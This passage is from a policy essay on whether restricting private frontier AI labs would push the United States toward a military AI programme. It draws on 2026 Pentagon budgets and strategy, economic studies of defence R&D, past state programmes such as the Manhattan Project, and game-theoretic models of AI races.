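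The strategy also relies on the companies, whose models the department wants to adopt quickly. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists the strategy's aims, which include more experiments with AI models inside the department, fewer bureaucratic obstacles to their use, and investment in areas where the United States already has an advantage, such as AI computing, model innovation and "entrepreneurial dynamism". GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth spoke of "tapping into America's commercial genius" and that Emil Michael promised to match the speed of the American AI industry. GenAI.mil, the portal for service members, had opened a month earlier with Google's Gemini (Arroyo's *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). Annett and Giordano's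 *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

In its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic was the one trying to impose a restriction. Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. The administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, then told federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it on ideological grounds (Newswav).

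The government responded by moving its work to other companies rather than building its own model. But the dispute gives officials a reason to want one, since a state laboratory cannot refuse a contract. Dependence on private suppliers could therefore lead to a military programme even without a campaign for regulation.

The closest case so far to a selective restriction came in June 2026. Trump signed a national security memorandum that told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The same month, his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, as Lau and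 colleagues recount. The episode shows that an administration can quickly restrict public access to AI while pushing the military to adopt it, without a new law. However, the restrictions limited who could use finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. The controls also cannot explain the January strategy, which came five months earlier.

Formal policy remained permissive. The executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). In late September, when the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

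The American record of 2026 therefore shows that a government can want more military AI without restricting its companies. A restriction might still add to the military effort, because a government that had cut off its own suppliers might spend more to make up for the loss, or hire the engineers those companies no longer needed. Only this extra effort would be an effect of the restriction, and nobody has yet been able to observe it.

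### Two beliefs that need not go together

The argument depends on campaigners persuading a government at once that AI is powerful and that it is dangerous. In Washington in 2026, different people held these two beliefs. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. He also dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as a "HOAX". The Indian Express' *Trump wants an ‘AI force’* (2026) interprets his proposed AI Force as signalling support for fast growth when some of the industry's own leaders were asking for a slower pace.

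Sanders and Casar hold the other belief. The Los Angeles Times reported that several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed their bill. The people most worried about AI therefore wanted a ban, but Trump, who saw AI as decisive, did not. Landau-Taylor's forecast was about a government that holds both beliefs, so the events of 2026 have not tested it. They do weaken the link he draws between the campaign and the military build-up, though, because Trump wants to win the race even while rejecting the campaigners' central claim.

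Interest in advanced military AI also predates the current bills. In July 2025, *Senate Bill 2604* proposed that the defense secretary set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

### From buying AI to building it

Military demand does not have to lead to a state programme at the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted one in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber "around 26/27" as officials realised that AI would be a decisive military technology, perhaps after discovering that China had infiltrated the leading American labs. They would then ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and the national security state would take over the research and the main data centres. His forecast is based on competition with China, and regulation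 plays no part in it.

Tabarrok answered a month later in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (2024). He accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises, including hundredfold increases in spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and agreed that the resulting systems would be essential to military competition. But he denied that a government takeover follows. This is compatible with his April post, because governments can race to put AI into their armies without taking charge of the research, so long as someone else does it and will sell them the results.

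By December 2026 the evidence favoured Tabarrok, though Aschenbrenner's forecast period had another year left. The Pentagon had a Superintelligence Office and an urgent strategy but still bought its models from companies.

If a severe restriction stopped the companies from producing better models, the military would have nothing new to buy from them. The government could accept that, build its own laboratory, or exempt the companies' work for the armed forces. An exemption would be the cheapest way to keep military AI advancing, because the companies already have the engineers, chips and methods. If a selective restriction leads to a military programme, that programme may therefore look more like a defence contract with OpenAI or Google than like the Manhattan Project.

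## How much private development a state programme could replace

A government that stopped its companies from training better models would need money, chips and researchers to continue the work itself. The worked example assumed that a state programme would replace a quarter of the lost progress. Spending figures, economic studies and earlier state programmes give some idea of whether the real share would be higher or lower.

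### What companies and armed forces spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which owns xAI, adds up to $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that the total is approaching the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence each year.

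The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027, set out in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), includes $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", $2.4 billion for classified work on "AI-enabled deterrence" and $500 million for projects that speed up AI adoption. Together that is about a fifteenth of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $46 billion every 20 days. The Pentagon might also spread its $46 billion over several years, since MeriTalk describes it as paying for a multi-year effort. The request includes another $53.6 billion for drones, but drones mostly apply existing AI.

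A state would not need to match all four companies, though, because their budgets also pay for warehouses and for data centres that serve ordinary customers. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion, $46 billion would pay for the compute of one developer of that size for a little over a year. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, the same sum would last less than four months by late 2027.

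None of the unclassified AI items in the request is for training a frontier model. The $46 billion would pay to replace scattered clusters of graphics processors with government-owned data centres, some of them close to regional military commands, and to buy small containerised computers for use in the field. The closest it comes to frontier development is a plan for regional centres to "support a strategic training core". That could mean training large models from scratch or adapting commercial models to military data, which takes far less computing power. The classified $2.4 billion might include a frontier project, but that sum would pay for only about three weeks of computing at Anthropic's rate.

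*Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $29.5 billion request, apparently part of the same programme, to build secure data centres and buy AI supercomputers. The Pentagon could probably use this hardware later to attempt a large training run for a frontier project, if it had the staff to design one.

Congress may never approve the $46 billion, which the administration put in a separate package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The package includes a $4.2 billion procurement line that received no money in 2025 or 2026 and has no ordinary funding, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. Two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee oppose the package, and one of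 them, Mitch McConnell, said it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no such bill (Defense Daily's *McConnell*). The Senate's own spending bill would fund nearly $69 billion of the administration's separate requests. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the beneficiaries, but not AI data centres.

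Money for existing AI software is tight as well. The armed forces buy most of it from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran has drained those accounts. An emergency request for $87.6 billion in June contained no dedicated money for AI software, an omission Lackey (2026) criticises in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey discloses working for Onebrief, which sells such software.

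China publishes no comparable budget. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, based on procurement contracts from 2020. That estimate predates ChatGPT and is a lower bound. Chinese state funds also invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or about $8 billion a year, but this was not a military programme. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, researchers at the same centre later read thousands of procurement requests from the Chinese army and found requests for drone swarms, target recognition and deepfake tools, often with short deadlines and fairly cheap tests. Like most of the American projects, these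 apply AI without advancing the frontier.

### Building beside the companies or taking them over

A state that builds its own laboratory alongside the restricted companies needs chips, electricity and researchers that the companies already have, and money alone cannot secure them quickly. Large data centres take a year or more to build, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers earn. The restriction would help the state somewhat, because companies that could not train larger models would order fewer chips and lose some of their staff.

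A new laboratory also adds nothing to the frontier until it catches up with the best existing models. Elon Musk's xAI, which had ample money and could hire freely, took about a year and a half from its launch in 2023 to come close to the leading companies. A defence ministry would probably need longer. A state programme could therefore replace almost no private development for the first two years, unless the government made the companies hand over their models and methods. The worked example assumes this handover, since its state programme contributes from the first month.

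If the government instead takes over the companies' chips and staff, it loses little capacity at the start because the same people keep working on the same machines. The state programme could then replace close to 100 per cent of private development. The government might take them over by buying the companies, passing a law to seize them, or signing contracts that reserve all their research for the military.

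Seizing private AI labs would be legally hard for an American president acting alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. President Wilson had Congress's authorisation when he took control of the railways in 1917. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners, and the government cannot compel researchers to stay.

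A takeover would only postpone the need for new public money. The companies pay for their chips with income from customers and capital from investors who expect future profits. If the government stopped selling the models, or kept the new ones secret, it would lose much of that income and have to pay for each new generation of hardware itself. The longer the takeover lasted, the more the Pentagon's small budget would matter.

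### Pooled computing power, bureaucracy and secrecy

A government that took over several companies could combine their computing power, which Forethought considers the main reason a single Western project might go faster. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. Three companies of equal size would together have three times the compute of each, which by that estimate is worth roughly six to eleven months.

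The gain from a takeover comes once, but bureaucracy slows the project every month. Suppose that country A in the worked example takes over its companies and immediately gains six frontier-months, but officials then slow its decisions, cutting its progress from 1 frontier-month a month to 0.9. For 60 months, the frontier stays ahead of where it would have been without the takeover. If progress falls to 0.8 instead, the advantage lasts only 30 months, and at month 36 the frontier is at 34.8 frontier-months rather than 36. A takeover could therefore bring forward a capability that was already close but delay one that was further off.

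Six months may be an overestimate. The companies use different kinds of chips in scattered data centres, and engineers would need time to make them work together. Many of the chips are also used to serve customers. Diverting them to training would increase the gain but cut the income that pays for new chips.

Forethought also expects a single project to produce fewer new ideas. If four companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding an important method in a given year, the chance that at least one found it would be 59 per cent. A single project that pursued only one approach would have a 20 per cent chance. The real difference is smaller, because researchers at rival companies read the same papers and move between employers. A large project could also have its teams compete, and Forethought expects some racing inside it. Merging would also reduce the time companies now spend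 rediscovering methods that their competitors keep secret.

Secrecy affects both the risk of theft and the speed of development. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on government security experts, but Forethought warns that it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Many researchers at the American companies are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get a security clearance. A classified project might lose them in its first weeks, and some could go to work for a competitor abroad.

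### Whether a government could run such a project

The economist Tyler Cowen and the technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer argue that governments build software badly. Plenty of American evidence supports this. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, a system for managing investigations, in 2005 after spending about $170 million. When the government opened HealthCare.gov, its health insurance website, in October 2013, only six people enrolled on the first day. Engineers from technology companies helped repair it.

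Private contractors wrote both systems, however. The failures came largely from the government, which kept changing its requirements and managed its suppliers poorly. Hiring OpenAI or Google to build a frontier model would not by itself solve that problem. But a frontier model is in some ways easier to commission than a health insurance website. It does not have to connect to dozens of old databases, a few hundred specialists can do the central research, and tests show fairly quickly whether a new model is better than the last.

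The Pentagon's Superintelligence Office shows little sign of being ready to run such a project. Palantir built the office's best-known system, Maven. In November the office's website named only two leaders, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who says that several other senior posts are empty. In July 2025 the office's predecessor turned to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for models, and the four companies agreed to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon inks deals with tech giants*.

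People who expect or favour a state project mostly accept that companies would do much of the work. Aschenbrenner compared the government takeover he predicted to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and thought only a government could protect their work from foreign spies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for human-level AI, with authority for the government to sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

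The best argument for a state programme is that a government has powers companies lack. It can move its own chip orders to the front of the queue, open federal land to power plants and waive permits that hold up construction. If electricity and building sites limit AI progress more than ideas do, these powers could make up for a good deal of bureaucracy. But a government can also use them to help private companies, so they give a state project an advantage only if the government withholds that help.

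### What economists have measured

Three studies show how military money and secrecy affect research. In all three, private companies remained free to innovate, so the results do not apply directly to a policy that restricts private labs while funding military AI.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether government-funded research and development (R&D) displaces private R&D or attracts more of it. They followed 26 industries in rich OECD countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may fund industries that are already growing. The study therefore used changes in national defence R&D, which depend largely on wars and politics, and assigned them to industries by fixed shares. Aerospace, for example, relies heavily on military funding, so a military build-up affects it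 much more than it affects textiles.

Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in private R&D in the same industry or firm. The amount of private R&D added per public dollar depends on the relative size of the two budgets. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3 billion of defence R&D led to an estimated $1.9 billion of additional private R&D, or 64 cents per dollar. For the United States as a whole, they estimate that defence R&D raises private R&D by $85 billion a year.

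They suggest three reasons: public money can pay for laboratories that also serve commercial projects, the discoveries it funds can help other firms, and it can support firms that have trouble borrowing. A selective restriction would block much of this, because companies would not be allowed to respond to a military discovery by starting their own frontier projects. The extra 64 cents would largely disappear or go into permitted work such as chips and applications.

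The restriction would also remove the main reason to fear that public money would displace private research. Displacement happens when both compete for a fixed number of specialists, because the government then only raises their wages or hires them away. If companies could no longer use those specialists for frontier work, the state could hire them without further loss at the frontier. New military funding would therefore add more state capacity than it does in an open market, but it would attract less private investment. The study also found that defence R&D in one country raised private R&D in the same industry abroad, where companies would not be subject to the restriction.

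In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US patent office placed on about 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions or filing for patents abroad. Because the government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, Gross could compare what happened to the affected inventions and to similar ones that had stayed open. He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it.

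This suggests that a classified AI programme would slow the flow of ideas between the state laboratory and everyone else. The immediate loss at home might be smaller than in Gross's study, because a restriction would already prevent companies from using many frontier ideas. The state laboratory would still miss improvements that outsiders might have made to its methods. After the restriction ended, companies would start from what they knew before it, unless the government published its results.

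The third study, *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021), examined a US Air Force programme for small firms that ran two kinds of competition at the same time. In the conventional kind, the Air Force specified what it wanted. In the open kind, firms proposed whatever they thought might be useful. The study compared firms that scored just above the cut-off for an award with otherwise similar firms just below it. Winning an open award made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and to sell its technology to the military later. Conventional awards had neither effect, but they made firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

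The open awards worked partly because firms could develop one product for both civilian and military customers. A ban on the civilian product would remove that advantage and give venture capitalists less reason to invest. A classified programme would also tend to use the conventional method of giving detailed specifications to a few cleared suppliers. The awards went to small firms and often started at tens of thousands of dollars, so they are better evidence about how to collect new ideas than about how to fund a multi-billion-dollar training run.

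### Three state programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a state developing a technology quickly. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb just under three years later, in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and used as much as 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, which is almost three times the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure but only about a sixth of what the four technology companies are investing in 2026. A determined government could outspend any private laboratory in the 1940s, but to keep up in AI it would need to spend a much larger share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did.

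Companies did most of the work on the Manhattan Project. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge. Those two sites received more than 80 per cent of the project's money, while the laboratory at Los Alamos received about 4 per cent. The project is therefore a better precedent for a state AI programme that contracts with existing companies than for one that starts from nothing.

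The Manhattan Project also avoided the loss of independent attempts that Forethought worries about. Nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so the army paid for several ways of enriching uranium and for plutonium production as well. It accepted the expense of duplication because speed mattered more than cost.

The Manhattan Project differs from a state AI programme in two ways that limit the comparison. First, the project had a known goal, since physicists already understood that a fast chain reaction in enough uranium or plutonium would cause an explosion. AI developers know how to improve their present models with more compute, but they don't know which further methods they will need. Second, the project had no private bomb industry to replace. Its success shows how quickly a state can add a large effort, but is weaker evidence of how much a state would lose by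 shutting down an existing one.

The Strategic Computing Initiative was one of two state programmes in the 1980s that tried to advance AI itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began it in 1983, planning to spend $600 million over the first five years, and spent about $1 billion over a decade. The agency promised a self-driving land vehicle for the army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. It expected faster chips, new computer designs and better AI software to be ready in time for each project. The vehicle could eventually follow roads, but the army could not use it in battle, and DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the programme advanced particular technologies, especially parallel computing, but did not achieve machine intelligence.

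Japan's trade ministry had started its Fifth Generation project a year earlier, in 1982. The ministry wanted computers that would reason by formal logic, understand ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. Japan's main electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute, and the government spent about $400 million over ten years. The institute built working machines with hundreds of processors, but few people found a use for them. Ordinary commercial computers had meanwhile become fast and cheap, and in 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

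| Programme | Years | Public cost at the time | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | about $2 billion | An atomic bomb | Success in under three years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | about $1 billion | Machine intelligence for three military systems | Useful components, but no machine intelligence |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | about $400 million | Computers that reason and understand language | Working machines with little practical use |

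The two AI programmes resemble a state laboratory that receives new money and works alongside private industry. Both were small compared with that industry. IBM alone spent several billion dollars a year on research and development in the mid-1980s. But the programmes' failure is weak evidence that a state would fail at AI now. Most private companies that sold specialised AI computers and software in the 1980s also collapsed, because nobody yet had the methods or the computing power that later made AI work. A state project in 2026 could start from methods that companies have already shown to work.

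A state programme could still repeat an earlier mistake by committing to one technical approach for a decade. Japan's commitment to logic machines did limited damage because private firms could develop something better, which customers bought instead. Under a selective restriction, no domestic company could overtake a state project that had chosen the wrong method.

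## How a rival state's response is modelled

Restricting private labs while funding military AI can speed up the frontier only if the state programme outpaces the companies it replaces or a rival state reacts by building faster. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several models of the rival's reaction.

A player's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the other player to do. Suppose China would spend 60 on military AI if it expected the United States to spend 100. If China would spend 70 when it expected the United States to spend 120, economists call the two countries' efforts strategic complements, because more effort by one leads to more by the other. If China would spend only 50 when it expected 120, the efforts are strategic substitutes. A government might spend more because it feels threatened,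 as in a security dilemma, or less because it no longer expects to win.

A selective restriction usually slows a country's overall AI progress while raising its military spending on AI. A rival could therefore speed up or slow down, depending on which change it responds to.

| | Rival responds to the slower overall progress | Rival responds to the larger military budget |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Rival slows down | Rival speeds up |
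| Substitutes | Rival speeds up | Rival slows down |

Some evidence suggests that armed forces watch foreign companies as well as foreign armies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how the United States could show rivals that it is holding back, cites a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to those of the United States. DeepMind had built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Officers who think this way might see limits on companies as national restraint, at least until they learned that military AI was exempt.

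### Richardson's equations

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist who also pioneered numerical weather forecasting, wrote the classic model of an arms race in the first half of the twentieth century. If x and y are the military spending of two countries, his equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which spending changes. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own spending holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

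If ab is greater than kl, restraint from cost outweighs mutual reaction, and spending settles at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If kl is greater than ab and both countries have grievances, spending grows without limit.

Suppose a and b are 0.4, k and l are 0.2, and g and h are 10. Spending in both countries then settles at 50. Country A now starts a military AI programme for reasons of its own, which raises g to 16. The table shows each country's yearly spending from a starting point of 50, first with k and l at 0.2 and then with stronger reactions, where both are 0.5.

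| Year | A, reaction 0.2 | B, reaction 0.2 | A, reaction 0.5 | B, reaction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 56 | 50 | 71 | 65 |
| 3 | 62 | 52.6 | 112.9 | 106.3 |
| 5 | 65 | 55.1 | 163.2 | 156.6 |
| Long run | 70 | 60 | no limit | no limit |

A's programme eventually raises B's military spending by a fifth if reactions are weak, but both budgets triple within five years if reactions are strong. Richardson's equations can also describe substitutes, where B spends less as A spends more, if B's reaction coefficient, l, is negative. With l at −0.2, A's new programme would reduce B's spending from 10 to 4.

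In Richardson's model, each state raises its military budget when the other does, so the model predicts a faster military build-up by the rival after a selective restriction. But the equations describe budgets rather than technical progress, and most of China's frontier work takes place in companies, so a fifth more military spending might barely change the country's pace. States in the model also react by fixed habit rather than choosing their best response. Richardson described the equations as what people would do if they did not stop to think.

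### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Many people who favour racing assume that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In both tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. A therefore does worse by holding back alone, but the game does not imply that A's restraint makes B race. B races either way, and a restriction that leaves B's speed unchanged can only delay the frontier.

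Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is now worth 2 instead of 5, and everything else is unchanged. Each player prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races, so the choices are complements. A player should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

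The payoff to racing alone could fall this far if the winner risked losing control of its AI or provoking a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute the prisoner's dilemma model to their opponents and argue that it overestimates the benefits of racing. They also think that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which fits a stag hunt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to China. They think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

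Neither game includes selective restriction as an option, because a government that adopts it restrains its companies while racing through its military. In a stag hunt, the rival's response would depend on how it interpreted the policy. It would slow down if it saw the restriction as real restraint, but would race too if it thought the government was still racing in secret laboratories.

### Trading safety for speed

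Much of the formal work on AI races builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

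A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, more information can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams at full enmity could each have any capability from 0 to 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. If both know both capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. When enmity is low, the risk can be higher if each team knows only its own capability than if both know everything.

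When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 times 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try to overtake.

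A restriction that reduced the leader's capability from 1 to 0.9 would cut its lead from 0.3 to 0.2 and its safety from 0.6 to 0.4. Its score would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, because the drop in safety would more than offset the lost capability. At full enmity the two effects would cancel exactly. The score determines who wins rather than when, so it doesn't predict speed. Still, a state programme with a rival close behind might relax its safety rules and recover some of the lost pace.

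Giving the work to the military might also raise enmity. At a lead of 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would halve the leader's safety. But a restriction that replaced several companies with one state programme would reduce the number of teams, which usually makes the race safer. For example, when no team knows any capabilities, the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is full, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 if there are two teams and 0.2 if there are five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge.

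### When a state would pause out of self-interest

In Armstrong's model, a disaster can be no worse than losing to the most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none.

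The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control, C, is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Uncertainty, σ, is how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states behave alike, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

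With s standing for the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and b for (1 − s)/σ, the frontrunner pauses in two cases:

- If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner does too when C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × (1 − P) − 1.
- If the laggard races, the frontrunner still pauses when C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The laggard's thresholds are the same, with P in place of 1 − P. When W = 1 and σ = 0.1, they are as follows.

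| Cost of losing control above which a state pauses | Equal capability | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any cost |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner, even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

The thresholds separate four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. At equal capability, costs below 1.6 lead to Preemption, costs between 1.6 and 8.9 to Trust, and higher costs to Safe Harmony. With a capability gap of 0.2, costs below 1.4 lead to Preemption, costs between 1.4 and 3.6 to Subversion, and higher costs to Safe Harmony.

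A selective restriction would narrow the capability gap, and in this model that makes the laggard more willing to pause. When C is 2 and the gap is 0.2, racing raises the laggard's chance of beating a pausing frontrunner from 12 to 38 per cent, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. With the same C and no gap, racing raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent but lowers its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.45. A state that is far behind has less to lose by racing. Closing the gap would therefore move the two states from Subversion to Trust.

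Closing the gap has less welcome effects at other values of C. If C is 1.5, the frontrunner starts racing as well, and if C is 4, a mutual pause that had been certain comes to depend on trust.

Funding military AI could cancel the benefit, because an army that keeps the best AI for itself makes losing worse for the rival. At equal capability, the threshold for pausing alongside a rival rises from 0.8 to 1.6 as W rises from 0.7 to 1. If C is 1.2, this increase changes Trust into Preemption. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers the threshold. With W at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 halves it to about 0.8.

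Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing opinion polls, open letters and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. President Trump's description of the danger as a hoax suggests that the White House's estimate of that harm, C in the model, is much lower. Even when both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually. The model shows the conditions under which states take fewer risks, but it gives no dates, so it doesn't show how much later the technology would arrive.

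### Pacing and secrecy

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can adjust their speed at any moment instead of choosing it once. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and the developers' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer stays within what that knowledge can handle, but beyond that point a disaster could end both developers' profits. A developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

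The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the developers race, and they cannot keep up a slower pace together indefinitely.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, so expectations decide.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but racing at all times is not.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example from the middle range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout, because the rival never slows down in return.

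Even in the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races at top speed until it catches up. If country B in the worked example behaved this way, it would keep its speed of 1 until it caught up in month 23, then slow down. An observer who saw B racing before then might wrongly conclude that restraint had failed.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay during which a developer's newest capability stays hidden. A longer delay gives a developer that cheats a larger head start, and in the middle range pacing can be sustained only if the delay is short enough. Companies release models to make money, a motive that doesn't apply to a classified programme. A selective restriction would therefore tend to lengthen the delay and make a rival less likely to slow down.

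This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information adds to the danger. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Developers that can keep reacting to each other can also make their restraint conditional on what the other does, which requires being able to see it. Relations between governments over several years seem closer to the second case. However, Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, and they suggest only that the results might extend to the United States and China.

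### How much a rival would slow down

Gan (2026) models a rival's reaction in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. If one company almost stops this research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power.

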